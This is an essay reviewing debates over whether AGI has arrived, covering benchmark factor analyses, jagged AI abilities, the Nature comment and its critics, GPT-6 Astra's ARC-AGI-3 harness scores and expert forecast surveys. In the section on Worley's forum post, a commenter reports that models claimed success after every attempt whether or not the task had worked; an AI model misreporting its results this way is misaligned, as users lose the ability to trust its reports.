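Larger samples also support a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. It attributes this partly to a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The choice of tests matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, which were only moderately related. It also describes a study by Ilić and Gignac in which one factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call this factor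 general *achievement*, because a model might do well on many tests by having been trained for all of them.

Even a perfect correlation between abilities would not show whether they are in human proportion. Suppose three generations of a model score 0.5, 1 and 2 in mathematics and 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 in memory, on scales where an adult scores 1. Each ability doubles each time, so a single factor would explain all the variation, but mathematics is always fifty times as strong as memory. Krakauer's method removes this kind of difference when it puts the benchmarks on a common scale. None of his five main benchmarks tests whether a model can remember something from one session to the next. Strong general factors are therefore good evidence that a model's exam-like abilities improve together, but no evidence that its faculties are in human proportion.

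### Why AI abilities are so uneven

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 field experiment in which management consultants used AI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that the AI substantially improved their performance on some realistic tasks but worsened it on others that looked similar. The paper argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use if people can't tell where it will fail.

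This kind of jaggedness is unevenness between tasks that seem equally difficult to people, which differs slightly from unevenness between faculties. A model might solve one logic puzzle and fail another that differs only in its wording, although both test reasoning. But the two kinds of unevenness often appear together. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner describes models that correctly answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice.

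Toner, who works at a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests several reasons for this. The most important is probably that some tasks are easier to check than others. A computer can check immediately whether a program runs or a sum is right, so developers can have a model practise millions of times and reward each success. Nobody can do that for business strategy, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good, or for arranging a summer of camps for three children with different friends and dates.

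Another reason is that some jobs are easier to put into words. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into a model. One of Toner's colleagues manages research grants through several awkward university websites with partly outdated instructions, and needs to know whom to call when something doesn't work. Most of that knowledge isn't written down. Toner adds that models do worse where people are actively trying to trick them, and that many jobs that look purely mental depend on physical experience. An event planner, for example, can do most of her work online but sometimes needs to walk around the venue.

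Uneven ability may also have causes inside the models. We usually can't tell which intermediate steps a large model has learned, so *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) uses an artificial task in which every step is known. A neural network sees a board of records. One layer of the task is five sums, one for each slot on the board. The other is predicting what kind of board comes next, which depends on the first sum and on a "mode" carried over from earlier boards. Learning to predict gave the network an uneven grasp of the sums, which explained part of its uneven success at prediction. If large models learn in a similar way, a skill that looks complete may rest on steps that the model has only partly learned. It is far from certain that they do, since the task is tiny and the explanation is only partial even there.

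If mutualism is right about people, it also explains why children are less jagged than models. A child can't keep improving at arithmetic without forming lasting memories. A model can improve at mathematics without that ability because the training process stores what it learns. Developers can train it for months, then freeze it and release it with no way to form lasting memories.

Toner expects AI to stay uneven for some time, though she allows that it could eventually surpass people at most or all things. The main argument against her is that an AI able to automate AI research would fix its own weaknesses. She accepts that this might be right. But researchers would still need a way to tell whether a fix had worked, and many of the weaknesses on her list persist because success is hard to check.

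### Why one word was once enough

In a separate essay, Toner argues that jaggedness made "AGI" stop being a useful term. She calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term appeared in the early 2000s, AI systems could read postcodes or filter spam, and every idea in the cloud was a long way off in roughly the same direction, so people could talk about AGI without saying which idea they meant.

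People could also once expect the differences between definitions of AGI never to matter. If AI had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Instead, it has met some and is far from meeting others. Toner thinks that today's systems are already within the range of things "AGI" could mean, so the term no longer helps to point out a goal. One person may use it for a model that already exists, another for an AI that could run civilization without us, and a third for a machine that works exactly like a human brain.

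She dates the change to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT was below human level in most ways but clearly general in a way earlier systems were not. It was closer to the child-like system in the invented example than to the specialist, though its abilities were much less even. The experts who disagreed about whether it was AGI could have agreed on every test result.

Toner's explanation fits the history, though the definitions differed from the beginning. Gubrud measured AGI against the human brain, while Goertzel and Pennachin deliberately didn't. This lack of clarity was harmless while AGI was far off. Toner would now replace the term "AGI" with more specific ones.

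Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, defended the concept of AGI in June 2026 by comparing it to driving to the Bay Area. The region around San Francisco has no exact boundary, but a driver can set out for it from Chicago without a street address. Needing an address once she gets close doesn't mean that the Bay Area was a confused idea or that she was wrong to head there.

The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks a vague concept must be useless. Whether it works for AGI depends on how far apart in time the different definitions are met. San Francisco and San Jose are only about fifty miles apart, so a driver who arrives in the wrong city has lost an hour on a journey of several days. If the first general system and the first system with a human-like memory arrive within a year of each other, "AGI" will have been accurate enough for most purposes. If they arrive fifteen years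 apart, people using the term will have meant substantially different things. The length of the gap could settle much of the disagreement between Toner and Irving. If ChatGPT counts as the first general system, the gap is already almost four years.

### Does a missing faculty hold back the rest?

The opposing view is that the three properties are linked, because a system with a serious gap will eventually fail to be general or human-level too. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which can't produce much power if one essential part is defective, however good the others are. They point out that most real tasks need several faculties at once. Following a film, for instance, requires seeing it, hearing it and keeping track of what has happened so far.

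Fourati makes a similar argument from studies of people, where limited working memory or slow processing can hold back reasoning and learning. The strictest version of his formula, with $p$ approaching minus infinity, gives a system the score of its weakest faculty. Under it, the jagged system in the invented example would fall from 1.2 to 0.1. He considers this version too severe to be practical, since improving any other faculty would not change the score.

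The engine comparison holds only for some tasks. An engine needs all its essential parts whenever it runs, but a mind can prove a theorem in one sitting without a lasting memory. GPT-5, which scored 57% overall on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The gap in its memory didn't prevent it from becoming very good at mathematics.

The link becomes much stronger for long tasks. Suppose a new employee gets 1% better at her job every working day, and a machine starts out twice as good as she is but never learns. She catches up after 70 working days. If the machine starts out ten times as good, she needs about 230 days, roughly a working year. A one-day trial would show the machine far ahead in both cases. These figures are invented, and real people don't improve at a constant rate, but the example shows why the length of the test matters,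 since high initial performance can make a missing ability to learn hard to notice for a while.

Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on how long the tasks are. A system that can't learn on the job might match professionals on seven-hour tasks, the average length in GDPval, but be a poor replacement for them over a year. Notes or a longer context window may only delay the problem.

*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes to detect such problems by testing twice. Its example is a model that scores 70% for reasoning, then 30% on similar problems a day later in a new session, which raises the question of which score belongs in an evaluation of AGI. Retesting would be a good way to check whether a model retains what it picked up during the first session, such as a user's preferences. It would be less useful for abilities acquired in training. A frozen model doesn't lose these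 abilities over time, so a day's wait shouldn't change its score unless the first session included helpful material that the second did not. The paper also suggests that a delay would expose a model that solves problems by matching them to its training data, but that model would still have the same training data after the delay.

Completeness and human-level ability are therefore linked, but only for tasks that use the missing faculty and have no good workaround. How many such tasks exist is an empirical question. If most valuable work turns out to require learning on the job, nobody will be able to build a human-level worker without a lasting memory, and completeness and human-level ability will arrive together for practical reasons, though generality could have arrived years earlier.

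### At least human-level at everything

AI Impacts argued that the first machine to match people at every skill would probably be superhuman overall, and Our World in Data agrees. In the invented example, if developers raise the jagged system's perception, memory and planning to 1 and change nothing else, its mean rises from 1.2 to 1.4. It would then at least match the adult in every faculty and beat her by a wide margin in half of them.

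The conclusion depends on progress being uneven across faculties. A system that improved like the child-like system, by the same amount in every faculty, would reach 1 in all of them at once and be superhuman in none. Recent AI progress has not looked like that. A developer could also give up some of a model's strengths to save money or repair a weakness, but would need a reason to give up all of them.

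A system can catch up with people in its weakest faculty and still be poorly proportioned, because its other faculties may have improved in the meantime. Suppose that by the time memory reaches 1, the other five have reached 10. The system is now completely general and at least human-level in every faculty, but its lowest score divided by its median is 0.1, hardly better than the 0.08 it had when it could remember almost nothing, so it still isn't proportionally complete. Such a system might well try to improve its memory first, even though most people would probably not regard an ordinary human memory as a defect.

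## Why do informed people disagree about whether AGI has been reached?

Two people may agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. If it can do many things but can't remember what happened yesterday, for example, one may count it as AGI and the other may not. Some disputes over real systems are of this kind. In others, the two sides expect different results from the same test, or disagree about whether any test could show that a machine is intelligent.

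### Claims about GPT-3 and GPT-4

In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which claimed that OpenAI's GPT-4 showed generality, or the beginnings of it. Krakauer summarizes their evidence as GPT-4's success on novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Chollet argues that training data can produce skill without any general ability to learn. His argument applies to this evidence because GPT-4's training text covered all four subjects at length. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 scores that fit both views. It earned 18 of 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but none for on-the-spot reasoning, which depends least on what a test-taker already knows.

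Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig went further in their essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They also used "AGI" to mean generality, the range of topics and tasks that language models could handle. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2023) replied a week later, in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, that such announcements were not new and still weren't true.

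Marcus's definition requires AGI to be "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". This includes human-level ability as well as generality, so a broad but unreliable model could meet Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition but not Marcus's. But Marcus also describes generality as the ability to cope with new things and says this is exactly where current AI is lacking, so clarifying the definitions does not settle that part of the disagreement.

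The novelist and programmer Robin Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI published the paper that introduced GPT-3. He thinks we should read the term plainly, and that its key word is "General". AlphaGo and AlphaFold each did one thing, while language models did many things that surprised even their builders. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI's researchers gave the model a few examples of a task in its input, and it did the task without retraining. Sloan says it beat models trained specifically for those tasks, though the paper's abstract claims only that it was sometimes competitive with them.

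He then imagines taking a laptop connected to the models of 2026 back to the researchers who wrote the paper, and is sure they would say it was obviously AGI. They might, but they already had GPT-3, so the thought experiment supports his claim about the models of 2026 but not about GPT-3, the model he chose.

Sloan concedes that the physical world is closed to these models, and that they have "immediate generality" but not the "eventual generality" of a diligent human who keeps working at an unfamiliar puzzle. He mostly agrees with Chollet. He also has a strategic reason for his announcement. Companies can keep raising money as long as AGI seems close, and he would like them to explain what they have already built. This may be a good reason to use the term, but it isn't evidence that the models are general.

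### The argument in Nature

In February 2026 the journal Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science. They argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. Erika Johnson describes their argument in an article for their university, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of it for an audience of philosophers. It goes roughly as follows:

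1. A generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. It needs breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance in them.
2. No exact threshold exists, but there are clear cases. Humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.
3. We shouldn't demand more of a machine than of a person. No person knows everything, masters every field or avoids all mistakes, so general intelligence can't require these things.
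4. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
5. The evidence comes in three tiers. The lowest is literacy and ordinary conversation. Next comes expert work, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Language models have reached the first two.
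6. So if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Chen and colleagues are therefore claiming both generality and human-level ability, measured against an individual person. They don't think cognitive completeness is necessary. For instance, they argue that an intelligent system doesn't need a body, because Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. They also argue that it doesn't need its own goals, because a system like the Oracle of Delphi, which answered accurately but only when asked, would still count as intelligent.

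Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds Chen and colleagues' definition shifty. It takes humans as its standard, yet they accuse people who think intelligence needs a body of being biased towards humans. They say we would call an alien intelligent even if it could only talk to us by radio. Story replies that the alien might be intelligent but wouldn't meet the definition, because it couldn't do some of the things humans do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, makes the related objection that Chen and colleagues use "general intelligence", "AGI" and "human-level intelligence" interchangeably.

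Memory is a harder case for them than the body. Nearly everyone can remember a conversation from yesterday, so that must be one of "almost all cognitive tasks", and GPT-5 couldn't do it without outside tools. One possible answer is that people with amnesia are intelligent too. David Duffy, another commenter, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doesn't think such deficits stop someone from being generally intelligent.

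But this kind of answer covers only one missing ability at a time. Hawking could barely move but had an excellent memory, and a patient with amnesia can still walk around and decide what to do next. To defend step 3 fully, Chen and colleagues would need to show that a system can be generally intelligent while lacking a body, a lasting memory and goals of its own all at the same time.

They also set aside the objection that models need far more data than children do. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of chess skill, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. The analogy works only if intelligence is a kind of skill, which Chollet denies, though neither side disputes how much data the models need.

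Some of the evidence in step 5 is also weaker than it looks. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. A perfect imitation of a person should score about the same as a person, so a much higher score suggests that the judges relied on poor clues and that the test is weaker evidence of intelligence than Chen and colleagues need. This problem doesn't affect their examples of expert work.

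### Do test results carry over to new problems?

In a reply titled *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the computer scientist Quattrociocchi, the behavioural researcher Capraro and the cognitive scientist Marcus accept that models do well on benchmarks but deny that this shows generality. A benchmark tests a narrow ability under controlled conditions, and developers can prepare a model for it. The three researchers cite medical research in which models answered accurately even when key information was missing, but became unstable when the conditions changed slightly. A model that gets the right answer without the information it needs is probably relying on something other than medical reasoning.

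Chen and colleagues claim that models show "flexible, general competence", and Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that models are flexible in the same sense. This disagreement is about evidence, so more testing on unfamiliar problems could show who is right.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while models tended to give confident answers. They present this as evidence that similar outputs can come from different processes. But confidence is also an output, so the experiment shows a difference in behaviour that testers can measure. That difference counts against human-level ability even for someone who cares only about behaviour.

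Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms earn meaningful returns from it. Firms can be slow to adopt a technology for reasons largely unrelated to its intelligence, and a productivity forecast doesn't measure what a model can do. Chen and colleagues also reject profitability as a criterion for AGI.

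Finally, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current models lack persistent goals and depend on people to set up and correct their work. Chen and colleagues agree that the models lack such goals but don't think general intelligence requires them. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition required "autonomous self-control", which supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues' view of how the field used the term, but it doesn't show that a system without goals of its own can't be general.

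### Could any behaviour show that a machine is intelligent?

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects to the definition of intelligence from which the Nature argument starts. He says the definition is circular if "cognitive" tasks are simply those that require intelligence. He also says it can't distinguish real intelligence from mimicry, just as defining gold as a yellow metal can't distinguish it from pyrite, and that it confuses intelligence with what intelligence makes possible, such as mathematics and science. Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

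He then argues that no computer has this capacity, because computers respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning. Form and meaning usually go together, so a good program can produce what an intelligent person would write. More data only makes the simulation more convincing. He compares AI to stage magic. However impressive Penn and Teller's tricks become, we know they aren't magic, because sleight of hand isn't the kind of method that could produce magic.

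The comparison works for magicians because everyone already agrees that sleight of hand can't produce magic. But whether computation can produce intelligence is the question in dispute, so Feser assumes his conclusion, which is the fault he finds in Chen and colleagues. Neurons also respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to their meanings, so anyone who thinks the brain is a physical mechanism needs to explain why the same argument doesn't rule out human intelligence. A commenter under his post asked whether there was anything specific that computers could never do because they lack intelligence. If there isn't, Feser could accept every published benchmark score without changing his argument.

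Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, makes a less sweeping objection on Daily Nous. He thinks we infer intelligence from behaviour together with what we know about its source. A large enough table of stored answers could in principle reply to anything a person typed, but only the people who wrote it would be intelligent. We can usually recognize fruit at a glance in a grocery store, but we would look more closely if we knew that many people were working hard to make convincing fakes. We have the same reason to look more closely at a chatbot that engineers have built to produce human-like text.

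Maudlin is right that step 4 leaves out our knowledge that other people have brains like ours. His example of a system that stores a reply to everything shows that good answers alone don't prove intelligence. But language models are far too small to store that many replies and must be doing something else, so the example doesn't show that they lack intelligence. He answers that language models show an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being impossibly large, but this assumes that they are unintelligent.

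In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to Nature, Vannacci (2026) also objects to treating people and models alike. He says we know that a language model works by using statistics to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. This explains its behaviour without supposing that it understands anything. To establish AGI, he says, we would need behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for.

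Probably no machine could meet this standard, because a program's mechanism accounts for everything it does. Humans would fail it too if neuroscientists completely explained the brain. We also can't work out which problems a model will solve just from knowing that it predicts tokens. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

### "Minimum viable AGI"

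Later in February 2026, Gordon Worley published *AGI is Here* on an internet forum, about two weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3. He tried to recall what he would have expected of AGI back in 2018, and wrote down four criteria. An AGI should be able to think, including in new ways; to plan; and to achieve goals, including subgoals it sets itself. It should also be flexible enough to make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a human can do.

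Worley thinks the new models clearly meet the first three. The fourth is debatable because they can't make a peanut butter sandwich, but he blames this mostly on their harnesses and expects better robotics would solve it. He calls the models "minimum viable AGI", meaning they are just general enough to deserve the label. He says they aren't complete because they can't yet keep learning as they work, and they lack a body and a full range of senses.

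He is therefore claiming that the models meet a low threshold for generality. Most of his evidence comes from programming, where he could delegate more to the models than he would to a junior engineer. The first commenter to object said that developers had designed the models for programming, and that the models are much less competent at other work. Another commenter, who had used Opus 4.6, thought it had a full set of useful skills for coding but doubted that it would do well at abstract work where feedback is poor.

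One commenter objected to the threshold, arguing that AGI can't have exceptions, so a system is narrow if it can't do some computer task that a typical person can. It is strange to call a system that fails at one task in a million as narrow as Deep Blue, but the definition is consistent, and Worley's claim is false under it. Another commenter thought the question was a waste of time because "AGI" refers to a loose collection of things, and that people should discuss what the models can do instead.

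One disagreement was about what the models could do, so choosing a definition couldn't settle it. A commenter said that the models couldn't follow clear, numbered instructions for extracting sections from books, and reported success after every attempt whether or not it had worked. Worley and others suspected that the prompt, the choice of model or the harness was at fault. The commenter suggested that Worley was mistaking what a model could do with a patient expert steering it for what it could do alone, in which case part of the generality would come from the expert. Worley also said that he wasn't trying to make a rigorous argument and had written the post partly because he was alarmed.

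### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the arrival of AGI. In an interview quoted by the AGI Society, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but he didn't present this as a test result. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

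Brockman's reasons suggest he had generality and human-level ability in mind. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), he stressed that Astra could fill out forms and work through spreadsheets and websites, often much faster than a person. He also cited its score on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that he credited 100,000 of Nvidia's chips with training the model. He had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March, when he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, 
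noted in response to the March claim that the term has no agreed meaning. If AGI first arrived in September, it hadn't been achieved in March, so Huang had either changed his mind or used the term in a different sense. He gave no definition either time, so we can't tell which property he was claiming.

Marcus made this complaint within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang plainly does, which is a good reason not to take his word for it, but it isn't evidence about what Astra can do.

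Marcus was more positive about the model itself. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum discussion, gleem quotes him as calling Astra "pretty impressive" and, by several reports, a genuine advance. Marcus felt vindicated because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needed explicit symbolic models of the world, and Astra builds them for some of its most impressive work.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh is denying that Astra is cognitively complete and that it has human-level ability at some simple tasks. A few such failures would refute the claim that Astra matches people at everything, but Brockman doesn't appear to have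 made that claim, so both men could be right.

In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney says she doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to judge by. OpenAI has described AGI as AI that is generally smarter than humans, and she rightly asks which humans, at what, and with what tools. But if nobody can judge whether Astra is AGI, we can't conclude that it isn't.

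### ARC-AGI-3 and its harnesses

The best independent evidence about Astra's ability to handle new problems comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's benchmarks, defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition requires both generality and human-level ability in learning.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. It set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the people who finished that level. This baseline is somewhat demanding because it leaves out everyone who failed.

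ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In the *Standard harness*, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and summarize long conversations (OpenAI calls this summarizing "compaction"). Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

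| Model | ARC Prize's usual conditions | Another harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times as high, according to OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 99.95%, according to the harness's developer |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9%, measured by ARC Prize |

The first two scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Within a few months, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra all scored much higher under the usual conditions, so at least some of the progress doesn't depend on the choice of harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many people did, including TNW in its own coverage. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

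The argument over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's low score to the official test conditions, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action, as The Decoder explains. ARC Prize replied that standard conditions without company-specific settings made the comparison fair. It now publishes both scores, but still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

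The scores measure different things. A person playing one of these games remembers why she made her last move. A model in the Standard harness has only its notes, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions people played under. Astra's results also suggest that the Standard harness measures note-taking as well as reasoning. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with no reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no reasoning effort and only 17.5% with low effort. But the Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

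If the harness matters this much, other models may be able to match Astra's 99.9%. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says that an older model, Claude Opus 5, scored 99.95% in its harness. The vendor is describing its own product, and ARC Prize hasn't confirmed the score. If the claim is correct, anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its ARC-AGI-3 score should say the same of Claude Opus 5 in that harness.

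ARC Prize wrongly expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Sloan said in January that big models struggle with new puzzles that people solve in minutes, and this result makes that remark outdated too.

However, the count of actions starts when the game does, so it excludes the model's practice during training. By AI Impacts' distinction, the result also isn't yet human-level ability at human cost, because the 99.9% run cost almost $19,000. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 attempts, many more than the number of games in the benchmark.

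ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop says "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet." The benchmark's games are small, their rules never change at random, and each has a fixed goal, while real problems are often messy and open-ended. Walsh adds that the benchmark covers only fluid intelligence and adaptation.

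### Astra and the other published tests

On 10 September the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

The proposed tests measure very different things. Turing's Imitation Game tests conversation, and the Lovelace Test asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain through its design. For both, the AGI Society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. Other proposals include psychological tests, Nilsson's Employment Test, and Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. A model that runs only on a computer could pass several of these tests but couldn't attempt the Coffee Test.

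OpenAI's own results for Astra are also very uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems so hard that almost everyone would score zero. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. We can't tell whether 41.4% is below human level unless we know how people do on the same tasks.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with another's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalize and check it. People may learn a lot about OpenAI's technology from the proof, but it isn't a reason to call Astra AGI.

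In his reply to Huang, Marcus pointed to a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They proposed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of a system's generality. Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus had helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, and some of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

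The criticism is fair if the ten tasks are a minimum standard for AGI, since most people would presumably fail it too. It is weaker if the tasks are only a way to recognize a very clear case. Either way, the definition that Marcus helped write doesn't support Huang's claim. Hendrycks and colleagues have published no score for Astra, so the claim is untested by their standard.

### Which disagreements are about the word?

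One way to find out is to restate each side's view without using "AGI", and see whether they still conflict.

| People | One view | The other view | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloan and Chollet | GPT-3 could do a wide range of language tasks | It couldn't learn new tasks as efficiently as people | Yes |
| Brockman and Walsh | Astra does a great deal of computer work very well | Astra fails at some things an eight-year-old can do | Yes |
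| Chen and colleagues, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Models' abilities carry over well to unfamiliar problems | They often don't | No |
| Chen and colleagues, and Feser | A system that does the tasks well enough is intelligent | It must also grasp meanings | No |

The first two disputes are resolved once each side says which property it means by "AGI", although people may still argue over which property should have the name. In the third, both sides mean generality but disagree about the evidence for it. Much of this disagreement is about contamination, because critics suspect that models were trained on something close to the test. Using new, private tasks can reduce that suspicion. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 should reduce doubts that models can work out unfamiliar rules, though not by much for problems that look nothing like a small game.

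Nobody contests that Astra got both scores. The harness dispute is only partly about evidence, because it is also about whether to test the model alone or with its developer's software. People who want to compare laboratories may reasonably choose differently from people who want to know what they can buy.

The disagreement about reliability is also partly about standards. Chen and colleagues excuse models' invented facts because people have false memories too, while Marcus requires reliability comparable to a human's. Both compare models with people, so they could count the errors that models and people make on the same tasks. But those counts might not be enough. One Daily Nous commenter pointed out that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her own answers may be wrong, and suggested checking such warnings against her actual mistakes. He thinks a model's mistakes are less predictable.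 Testers could run the same check on a model, and if it did badly, its errors would be more serious than a professor's even if they were no more frequent.

Tests wouldn't settle the fourth dispute, because Feser disagrees with Chen and colleagues about what intelligence is. But evidence can bear on some philosophical objections. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay from October, argues that AGI is impossible because it would require modelling systems of a kind that mathematics can't adequately model. It responds to the theorems showing that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, and to the argument that rising benchmark scores show general abilities developing. If the essay is right, there should be things that people can do and machines never will. A machine doing them would be evidence against the essay, but not against Feser's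 argument.

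## What turns on the word in forecasts, contracts and safety planning?

Whether someone thinks AGI arrived with GPT-3 or is decades away need not affect how they use AI software, but it matters when a decision depends on what "AGI" means. Governments and companies plan around forecasts of "human-level" AI, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and people who work on AI safety have to decide which systems to prepare for.

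### Every task and every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks some when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist and others when "full automation of labor" will be possible. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that the first requires machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task, and the second at every occupation.

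Both questions are about whether machines could match human workers at the same cost or less, not whether employers will use them. A system could meet either definition even if its balance of faculties were very different from a human's.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and combined their answers into one forecast for each question. In these forecasts, machines have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but the chance that they could fully automate every occupation doesn't reach 50% until 2116.

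AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest edition of the survey. The researchers answered in December 2024 and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, according to the Hungarian press article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026). Both forecast dates are now earlier, and the gap between them has narrowed but is still more than half a century.

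| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance: every task | 50% chance: every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is odd because full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. A radiologist's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, talking to surgeons and writing reports. A machine that could do every one of those tasks better and more cheaply could presumably do the job. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the phrasing of the questions may contribute.

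One possible reason is that "task" makes people think of something short and self-contained, such as fixing a bug, while "occupation" makes them think of a whole year of responsibility. Calling a client to ask what a clause was supposed to mean is one of a legal translator's tasks, but people may not think of it until someone asks about translators.

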